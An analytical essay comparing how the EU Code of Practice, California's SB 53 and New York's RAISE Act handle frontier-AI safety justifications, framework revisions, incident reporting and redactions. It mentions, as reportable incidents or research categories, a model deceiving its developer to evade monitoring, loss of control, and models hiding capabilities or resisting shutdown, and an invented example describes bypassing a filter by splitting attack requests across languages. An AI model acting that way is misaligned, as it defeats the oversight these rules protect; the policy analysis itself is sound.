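Measure 1.1 of the Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires an EU Framework to contain "a description and justification" of the developer's acceptance criteria. Measure 7.2 requires "a detailed justification" of the conclusion about each model. California's law uses "describes" for the framework and requires "summaries" in the transparency report. New York's law uses "describes in detail" for the framework, which calls for a fuller account of what the company does but still not for its reasons.

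A description has to be accurate and complete, and a justification also has to be convincing. Suppose a company truthfully writes, "We release any model without a filter if it scores below 60% on our biology test." This describes the company's threshold but does not justify it, because it gives no reason to think that a model scoring 59% is safe. The AI Office could object to the missing reason, but a state attorney general would probably have to show that the company had broken its own rule or misled the public about it.

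Section 22757.12 of California's law does require a "justification" in two cases, when a company materially changes its framework and when it redacts a published document. A company must therefore publish its reasons for raising its biology threshold from 60% to 70%, but not for setting it at 70% from the start. New York's act has the same two requirements.

The part of the American frameworks closest to an argument is the review of "adequacy of mitigations" before a company deploys a model. Safeguards can only be adequate by some standard, so an honest description of this review will probably reveal something about the company's standard. But the framework describes the review only in general terms. For a particular model, the company might have to say in its transparency report that the review took place, but it would not have to explain why the reviewers were satisfied.

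### The invented biology model in California

The invented company in the earlier example had to write a seven-step argument for the AI Office because its safety margin raised the model's score from 44% to 62%, above the 60% tier.

A company might never make that argument in California, where the law requires no margin. If it wrote its framework only for California, it could ignore the 18-point margin and compare 44% directly with 60%. It would then report that it had tested whether the model helps with biological weapons and that the model had not reached the threshold. It could release the model without the filter on which its European justification depends.

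A company that sells in both markets would probably write one framework that includes the margin. California requires the company to follow its framework, so it would have to treat the tier as reached there too and apply the safeguards. But it could leave most of its reasoning out of the Californian documents.

| Part of the EU justification | What California requires in writing |
|---|---|
| The risk is acceptable with these safeguards | Nothing |
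| A novice would need the model's help for at least six weeks | Nothing |
| A filter, account reviews and identity checks limit access | A summary, if the framework requires these safeguards |
| Testers attacked the filter for 2,500 hours and found three ways round it | A summary, if this was part of a risk assessment under the framework |
| Staff close each new gap within three days, too soon for the novice to finish | Nothing |
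| Security would stop the thieves the company considers likely to try | A general account of how the company protects unreleased weights |
| A novice could get occasional answers but not sustained help | Nothing |
| Certain events would void the argument | Nothing |

California's documents would show that safeguards exist, but not why the company thinks they are enough. For example, the company might be assuming that a novice needs six weeks of help. A biologist might be able to refute that assumption, but the transparency report would mention the model's filter without mentioning the assumption. The AI Office would receive the assumption in the Model Report and could ask a biologist about it, although the public might never see it.

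### Whether the Model Report is a safety case

Feakins and colleagues quote a common definition of a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A good Model Report would meet this definition even without the diagrams engineers often use, because careful prose can contain the same claims.

The work behind the report also resembles established practice in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues describe a process in which a team identifies hazards, assesses and controls the risks, sets an acceptable level of risk and records the results. The Code's four-step cycle involves much the same work, and its lighter tests during development partly address the complaint that AI developers begin a safety case only after they finish the model.

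There are several reasons to withhold the name:

- **No required structure.** A developer may write fifty pages of test results followed by a conclusion, and an AI Office official would have to work out which result supports which claim.
- **The developer's own criteria.** The developer writes both the standard and the argument that the model meets it.
- **Estimates in words.** If a company calls an attack "unlikely", a critic cannot easily show that it was wrong, even after an attack has happened.
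- **An argument only at the end.** The lighter tests during development need not lead to any written argument. Feakins and colleagues would expect a safety case to cover earlier choices as well, such as whether to change the training data to limit knowledge of weapons.
- **A voluntary route.** The duty to justify binds only developers who rely on the Code.

The missing structure would be the easiest of these to fix. A rule could require developers to number their claims and state the evidence for each. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals that would turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because each argument has to fit its own system and change with it. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular claims, but it doesn't count against a rule that fixes only the layout.

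The developer's freedom to set its own criteria is a more serious weakness, but it does not make the exercise pointless. A company that chose a lenient limit would have to defend it in writing to a regulator that can compare it with other companies' limits. Estimates given in words are harder to excuse when the company has the data for a numerical range, but without that data a percentage would only make a guess look precise.

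Researchers often recommend safety cases for AI because the method has worked in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this reasoning holds only if AI developers adopt the techniques those industries use. The same condition applies to anyone who defends the Code by comparing it with nuclear regulation.

The Code therefore requires a Model Report to contain most of what a safety case contains, and a developer that took the duty seriously would write one. The Code does much less to make the argument clear or compelling. A compelling argument has to persuade someone other than its author, but the Code lets a developer release its model before anyone outside the company has accepted the argument.

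### How American bills lost their tests of acceptable risk

American legislators twice passed bills that would have barred the release of models that were too dangerous. The strongest version was an early draft of SB 1047. According to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer's safety protocol would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would also have had to identify tests sufficient for that assurance and, from 2028, get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. These duties come close to requiring a safety case that somebody outside the company must accept.

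By the time the legislature passed the bill in August, "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance". The change made the duty easier to meet because care concerns the developer's conduct, and a careful developer may still lack the evidence of its model's safety that assurance requires.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still barred a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same test applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or complying with the law. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in one of the ways the bill listed, or a comparably grave harm.

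The bill also listed factors that courts could consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Each year, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. This was close to a duty to look for defeaters. But the developer could have submitted the first statement up to 30 days after release, so the officer might not have looked for flaws until after the release.

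Governor Newsom's veto ended the bill. In the accompanying message, he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

SB 53 never contained a ban, but the July 2025 version would have required developers to explain any deployment that "would pose a catastrophic risk", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to publish the reasoning behind the decision, how they made it, and the limitations of their assessments. They would also have had to disclose how much time and access outside assessors had, and any limits on what those assessors could tell the public or the government.

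The duty to give reasons had a large gap. A developer that concluded, perhaps wrongly, that its model posed no catastrophic risk would not have had to explain that conclusion. A safety case, by contrast, requires the developer to argue that its system is safe. Still, the public would have seen a company's reasons for releasing a model it considered dangerous.

The duty was gone from the bill by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that month that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and it listed simpler disclosure requirements among the changes. It gave no scientific reason for removing the duty.

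New York initially went further than SB 53, though it later retreated. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed that June, forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, other than for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance, so the ban would have covered some models that the public never saw. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

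The act did not require the developer to write down why it considered a risk reasonable. Its ban was worded broadly enough that the attorney general could have sued over a model that its developer sincerely considered safe, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the ban as covering models that the developer had determined to be too risky.

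The text that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 does not require a yearly independent audit. According to MultiState, they had already removed that requirement, though Cooley's comparison of the two states lists it among the provisions that the later amendment removed.

According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with California's. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some provisions but not the ban. On this point, the replacement text published by the New York State Senate retains only a legislative finding, which imposes no duty, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". California's law contains the same finding. If a developer now concluded that its model posed an unreasonable risk, neither state's frontier AI law would itself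 forbid the release. The developer would still have to follow its own framework and report honestly, and other law, such as negligence, might apply.

### The dispute over requiring reasons

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for a federal law. It mainly objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under the law itself to reduce it.

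The group also objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so it will probably reach only the worst cases. A law that requires only a description makes this problem worse, because a company can satisfy it with general statements that would fit any model. A statement such as "We assess risks and apply appropriate safeguards" may well be true, but outsiders cannot test it.

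The California governor's expert working group gave the critics support. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, presents SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. But as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the group's report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report cited the tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and called for independent verification.

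In 2024, the Assembly committee defended a ban on the most dangerous releases as "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It argued that the risk assessments in SB 1047 broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, the bill would mostly have required companies to act on the results of assessments they were already doing.

Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. The Assembly committee's analyses cite the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, in which early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for proof could leave society unprepared. Disclosure lets legislators act without guessing, because they can learn from the reports before deciding what to require. California's legislature wrote that it was building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and that more legislation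 might be needed.

The research gives defenders some support. Ziosi and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on managing the risks of frontier AI, and they call methods for anticipating misuse immature. If the law demanded a convincing argument before researchers knew how to make one, companies might produce confident documents based on weak evidence.

Bans based on "unreasonable risk" also face a legal objection. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the 2025 text gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what the phrase meant. A company could hardly know in advance whether a release was lawful. SB 1047's list of factors for judging reasonable care would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

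These objections are stronger against a legal limit on risk than against a duty to give reasons. Any company that releases a model has already decided, on whatever evidence it had, that the model is safe enough. It can explain that decision without settled science, and an honest company would say where the evidence is weak. The Code takes roughly this approach. Its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the data do "not yet permit a complete assessment", but the Code still requires the developer to justify its conclusion.

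Some shortcomings do not come from the science. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts disagree from those on which experts largely agree but companies have not followed through. Companies can already list the ways people might misuse their systems, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not do so systematically.

Whether disclosure leads to better rules, as its defenders promise, depends on what companies disclose. A legislator who wants to know whether a 60% threshold is sensible will learn little from a statement that a model did not reach it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have served the defenders' purpose better, because its disclosures would have shown how companies reasoned about their most dangerous releases.

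The best argument for the American approach is that its documents are public. Researchers, journalists and rival companies can compare them and ask about omissions. A justification sent to the AI Office may have only a few expert readers, and if they lack the time or skill to challenge it, the longer document achieves little. Companies may also let lawyers write a mandatory justification, which would make it more cautious and less informative.

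New York could take a middle course. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to require developers to publish their reasons for releasing any model that reaches one of their own thresholds. The state would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and critics would have an argument to examine.

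## When the documents must be revised

A safety argument applies to one model in one set of circumstances, and both change after release. Developers keep training the model, connect it to new tools and let it work longer on each problem. Attackers also find new ways around its safeguards. In the invented biology example, a study in which novices finished the dangerous work in four days instead of six weeks would badly weaken the company's argument, even if the model had not changed.

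The evidence can also go out of date before it is complete. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much its models help with dangerous biology, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Updating an EU Model Report

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

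1. One of the conditions that the developer listed as voiding its justification has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances* (the tools and access it has) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer.
3. The model's use, or the way companies build it into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
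4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, or have greatly improved the methods of testing.

The first ground gives legal weight to the developer's own list of defeaters, which gives the developer a reason to keep that list short, since each specific condition is another event that could force a rewrite. The fourth ground covers other companies' products, so an accident with a rival's model can reopen the case for the developer's own model. Developers must monitor their models after release to notice such events, for example by collecting user feedback or watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

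The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update after it learns of the problem. But if a change that the developer plans to put on the market requires an update, the developer must complete the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change.

Much therefore depends on which changes count as material. METR quotes Commission guidelines that treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company might spend a year selling improved versions from a single run, and Measure 7.6 would determine which of them needed a full assessment.

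Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

The schedule helps catch gradual change. If the biology model gained 2 points a month from its starting score of 44%, the company might dismiss each gain as immaterial, but after six months it would have to reassess a model that scored 56%. The schedule does not cover a model that is no longer among the company's most capable, even if it has many users and the company keeps improving it.

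OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes a looser version of these rules. OpenAI writes that every six months it will "determine whether to update" the report, and that it will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not "materially changed". The Code requires the update unless an exception applies, and its first exception covers only models that have not changed at all. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its EU Framework, so the full version may follow the Code more closely.

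### The yearly check of the EU Framework

Measure 1.3 requires a developer to assess its company-wide Framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. The developer must do so sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company has stopped following it. For example, the developer might be planning to change its training methods, or its safeguards might be becoming less effective.

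The assessment has two parts. For *adequacy*, the developer considers whether its procedures suit the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to build and use them over the next year. For *adherence*, it records each departure from the Framework and the reason for it, and plans remedies for any that could recur.

Anthropic's review in October 2024, before the Code existed, illustrates what an adherence check can find. According to the change record for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and those in one area were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval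 to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That reason is plausible, but a company that breaks its own rule can always return to compliance by relaxing the rule.

Under the Code, a developer that did this would have to explain the change in a changelog and keep its Framework at least state-of-the-art. It must give the AI Office the updated Framework within five business days of approving it. The Code does not expressly require the developer to send the assessment too, so officials may have to ask for the list of lapses.

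### Reviews and changes under the American laws

Section 22757.12 of California's code requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer does not have to publish the review or use it to check whether it kept its promises. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the same yearly review and 30-day deadline in New York's amendments.

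The section does not define a material modification. Raising a numerical threshold should count as one. But if a framework mentions only "thresholds that our experts consider appropriate", the company can change the number without changing the framework, and the public may never learn of it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make as it implements the law. Requiring more detail would bring more changes under the 30-day rule.

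A new version of an existing model requires a new transparency report only if it is "substantially modified", and each large developer sets its own test for what counts as substantial modification. The table compares the consequences of five events.

| Event | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes a model materially more capable | Full assessment and updated Model Report before the new version's release | New transparency report if the version is "substantially modified" |
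| The developer adds powerful tools to a model | The same, if the change materially undermines the justification | Unclear |
| Outsiders find a lasting way round a safeguard | Updated Model Report within a reasonable time, if the safeguard matters to the justification | No new transparency report |
| A similar model from a rival causes a serious incident | Updated Model Report, if the incident materially undermines the justification | No new transparency report |
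| The developer raises a risk threshold | Updated Framework with reasons, available to the AI Office within five business days | New framework and justification published within 30 days, if the change is material |

An American transparency report records what the developer found before release. A developer may have to report a later incident to the state, but the incident alone does not require it to revise the transparency report.

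### Loosening a limit before a release

Suppose a company has promised to use a strong filter on any model that scores above 60% on a biology test. Its new model scores 65%, and the filter is not ready. If the company raises the threshold to 70%, it can release the model without the filter and still comply with its framework. None of the three regimes expressly forbids this.

California's 30-day period makes the problem worse. The company could adopt the new threshold on 1 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the change on 31 March. For four weeks, the public would compare the model with a limit the company had abandoned. The state could argue that the published version binds the company until a new one is published, but the statute does not settle the point. It would also be risky for the company to write in its transparency report that the model "did not reach our threshold"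 while its website still gave the threshold as 60%. A careful company would publish the new framework before releasing the model.

The law sets no standard for the justification either. A company might well satisfy the law by writing, "Our competitors have released similar models without this filter." It would still have to publish that reason, and anyone could compare the date of the change with the date of the release.

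The company would have a harder task under the EU's Code, because it would have to justify the new threshold, explain in the changelog why it changed the old one, and then justify the model's risks in the Model Report. But it would have five business days to provide the updated Framework, so the AI Office might receive the new threshold after the model went on sale.

A company can also write exceptions into its framework. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. A company that used such a clause would be following its framework, so it might not have to justify a change publicly. Disputed wording can have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called part of its framework "ambiguous" when a watchdog accused it of a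 breach.

It is sometimes reasonable to loosen a threshold, because the test it depends on may later prove to be a poor guide to danger. If companies could never relax a limit, they would probably choose weaker limits at the start. Rather than ban loosening, regulators could hold each model to the framework in force when its final testing began. Companies could still correct mistakes for later models, but they could not loosen a limit to clear a model that had just exceeded it.

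### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks, on 15 April 2025. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk and would ask only whether a risk reached the "high" or "critical" level. It also added research categories, such as whether a model can hide its capabilities or resist being shut down. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reports that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the old policy, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

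OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Some experts praised the new version's clearer categories, but others were critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it better organised but "totally inadequate", especially on misaligned models, partly because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

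Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that the change came right before OpenAI released its o3 model. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that o3 would have breached the old policy.

The EU's Code later limited the effect of one change by bringing harmful manipulation back into OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets out no levels for it, though it sets out levels for the Code's other three risks.

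### Anthropic's revisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security, called the ASL-3 standard, for models above certain thresholds. Anthropic narrowed this standard on 14 May 2025. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers this security had to stop. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month.

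Even if California's law had been in force, a developer that considered such a change immaterial would not have had to justify it. The Code requires reasons for every update to a Framework.

The rewrite of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, was much larger. Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. The new version dropped this language, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The new version also turned some future safeguards, including protection against theft by state-level attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a *Risk Report* every three to six months explaining why it continues to develop and deploy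 its models.

Anthropic deleted a commitment to write something close to a safety case. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, with no binding commitment to write such a case. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Risk Reports may include some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

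Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because it had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It wrote that it would rather restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels" than define the later safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet. It also cited "heightened competition" in a press statement reported by Firstpost.

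Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that the old policy already had an "escape clause" in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The threat of a costly pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without being as transparent.

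However, an honest report of the risk is not a substitute for a limit on it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could now publish a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still justify deployment. The EU's Code does not allow its signatories to proceed on that basis.

The February rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably fell outside California's 30-day rule, although the law was already in force. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It wrote at the time that the law would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic published its reasons for abandoning its pause commitment the same day it did so, and it has logged later changes to the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. But California's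 law apparently did not require it to explain any of these changes. OpenAI likewise now keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote for regulators, so it too can put its more ambitious promises in a document that the 30-day rule may not cover.

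## Public versions, confidential filings and redactions

The AI Office receives the most detailed safety documents, but the public may see only summaries of them. California and New York require developers to publish their main documents, with redactions where necessary. The two states keep two other kinds of filing confidential.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
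| EU Framework | AI Office, within five business days of approval | A summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market | A summary, where necessary |
| EU serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing that the Code requires |
| American frontier AI framework | Everyone | The whole document, apart from redactions |
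| American transparency report | Everyone | The whole document, apart from redactions |
| American summary of risks from internal use | Cal OES in California, the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York | Nothing |
| American critical safety incident report | The same two state offices | A yearly report with anonymised, combined information |

### What goes to the AI Office

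Under Measure 1.4 of the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, a developer must show the AI Office the unredacted text of its Framework within five business days of approving it. Under Measure 7.7, the developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For example, an American company that used classified material to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons might have to withhold the results from European officials.

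A developer can launch a model before finishing its report. The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. In the interim report, the developer must justify proceeding and describe any developments that change the wider risks.

Suppose a company launches a model on Monday 1 March 2027. The AI Office would have the company's argument around then, but might not receive the test results, samples and account of the safeguards until 22 March. For those three weeks, officials could look for gaps in the reasoning but not check the evidence, while the public was already using the model.

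Article 78 of the AI Act governs how the AI Office must handle these documents. It requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities must also keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

Measure 10.2 requires a developer to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A published summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

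The developer first decides whether a summary is necessary. It could argue that officials and its chosen evaluators can assess the risk without the public's help. A critic could reply that publication is itself a way to assess risk, because outside researchers often find faults that a company and its regulator have missed. OpenAI, at least, has published a summary of its Framework.

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that the Commission holds, including the full text of a Model Report. The Commission must refuse if releasing a document would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Applicants can take a refusal to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. An applicant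 would therefore probably do better to ask for one part of a Model Report, such as the criteria for acceptable risk, than for all of it.

### Filings that the two states keep confidential

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code exempts incident reports and summaries of internal use from the Public Records Act, the law that lets people request state documents. Inside Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

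California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits on public access. In Senate Bill No. 53, the legislature argued that publishing the filings could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold a report about a fault the company has not yet repaired, but the exemption has no time limit, so it still applies years after the repair.

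The public will instead get a yearly report from Cal OES that anonymises and combines information about incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Because the law covers few companies, Cal OES may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved. New York's first yearly report is due a year later and must also include any changes to the act that the supervising office recommends.

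New York exempts the same two kinds of filing from its freedom of information law, but with an apparent drafting error. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts internal-use reports sent under section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. Someone who wanted to read a summary could try to exploit the mismatch, though a court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention.

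### How quickly developers must report incidents

The three regimes differ both in their deadlines and in which events count. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline depends on the type of harm. Each American law sets one general deadline for four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
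- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The table applies these rules to five events. New York's deadlines apply from 1 January 2027.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
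|---|---|---|---|
| A model's involvement leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic under the act | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no deaths or injuries | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A developer loses control of a model and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model's involvement leads to serious damage to property | 15 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic under the act | 72 hours, on the same condition |
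| A model deceives its developer as described above, but does no harm | No fixed deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The second row shows the largest gap. The theft of a leading model's weights could give a criminal group a version with no safeguards, yet neither state would require a report unless the theft resulted in death or injury. Nor would either state require a report of a cyberattack by a model if it caused no catastrophic harm, which may explain why SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack that Pho reported. The Code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and to track incidents throughout a model's lifecycle.

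California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislative leaders negotiated the stricter rule.

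Suppose a company finds strong signs on a Monday that its model has been deceiving the monitoring system, and takes three weeks to confirm it. In New York, the report would be due by that first Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and report 36 days after the first signs. Under the Code, reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is also enough to start the reporting period.

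Because early reports are often incomplete, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of its resolution. The American laws require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers may amend a report if they learn more, but they do not have to.

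### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature allows developers to redact the documents they publish under section 22757.12. A developer that wants to do so has to work through four points:

1. **The document.** The rule covers what the developer publishes, which includes its framework, its transparency reports and its reasons for changing the framework. It does not mention the confidential summaries for Cal OES.
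2. **The ground.** The redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.
3. **The explanation.** The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits.
4. **The full text.** The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, but does not have to send it to the state.

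New York's act has almost the same wording. Neither law lets a company redact information because it is embarrassing or because the company fears a lawsuit. Trade secrecy is the ground companies could most easily stretch, but it does not cover everything they would like to keep private. The information generally has to be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

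Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, drafts this passage for its transparency report on Heron 3:

> Heron 3 broke into the simulated network in 34% of attempts, above our 30% threshold. We therefore added a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Outside testers got past it by splitting an attack into small requests in different languages. They told us the filter was not ready for release. Our staff now review accounts that show signs of this method.

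A proper redaction would remove only the method:

> Heron 3 broke into the simulated network in 34% of attempts, above our 30% threshold. We therefore added a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Outside testers got past it by ████████. They told us that the filter was not ready for release. Our staff now review accounts that show signs of this method.
>
> *Note: We have removed nine words that describe a way round the filter. Publishing them would help people carry out cyberattacks.*

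The note explains what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the method. Readers still learn that the filter has a weakness and that the testers objected to the release.

An excessive redaction might look like this:

> Heron 3 broke into the simulated network in ███ of attempts, above our ███ threshold. We therefore added a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. ████████████████
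>
> *Note: We have removed confidential business information.*

Larkfield would struggle to defend this version. "Confidential business information" is not one of the permitted grounds, and readers cannot tell from the note whether the missing text concerns a score, a method or a complaint. The two percentages are unlikely to be trade secrets, since competitors can run their own tests on Heron 3 once it is on sale. Publishing the testers' warning would embarrass Larkfield but would not help an attacker. Omitting it could also breach the separate ban on misleading statements, because readers might assume that the filter works well.

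But Larkfield could keep the warning private more easily by deleting the sentence from the draft, because the law requires only a summary. It could then publish the shorter report with no redaction and no note, and would only have to make sure that the remaining text was not misleading. A company that writes in generalities may therefore never need the redaction rule, which matters most to companies that publish detailed documents.

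Outsiders can do little about an excessive redaction themselves. Under Senate Bill No. 53, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. A journalist could complain to the attorney general if the company's note explaining the redaction gives no valid reason, and a safety employee who had seen the full text could report the redaction. New York's act expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations. In either state, the attorney general would need the unredacted text, which the company keeps, to judge whether a redaction was necessary.

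### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would immediately help an attacker, such as a way past a filter, the laboratory problems that a model can solve, or the layout of the defences around its weights. Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker but legitimate reason. An EU Model Report, for example, includes the developer's plans for the next six months, which would be useful to its rivals. Companies may also write more frankly for a regulator than for the public, because candid statements in a public document can be used against them in a lawsuit.

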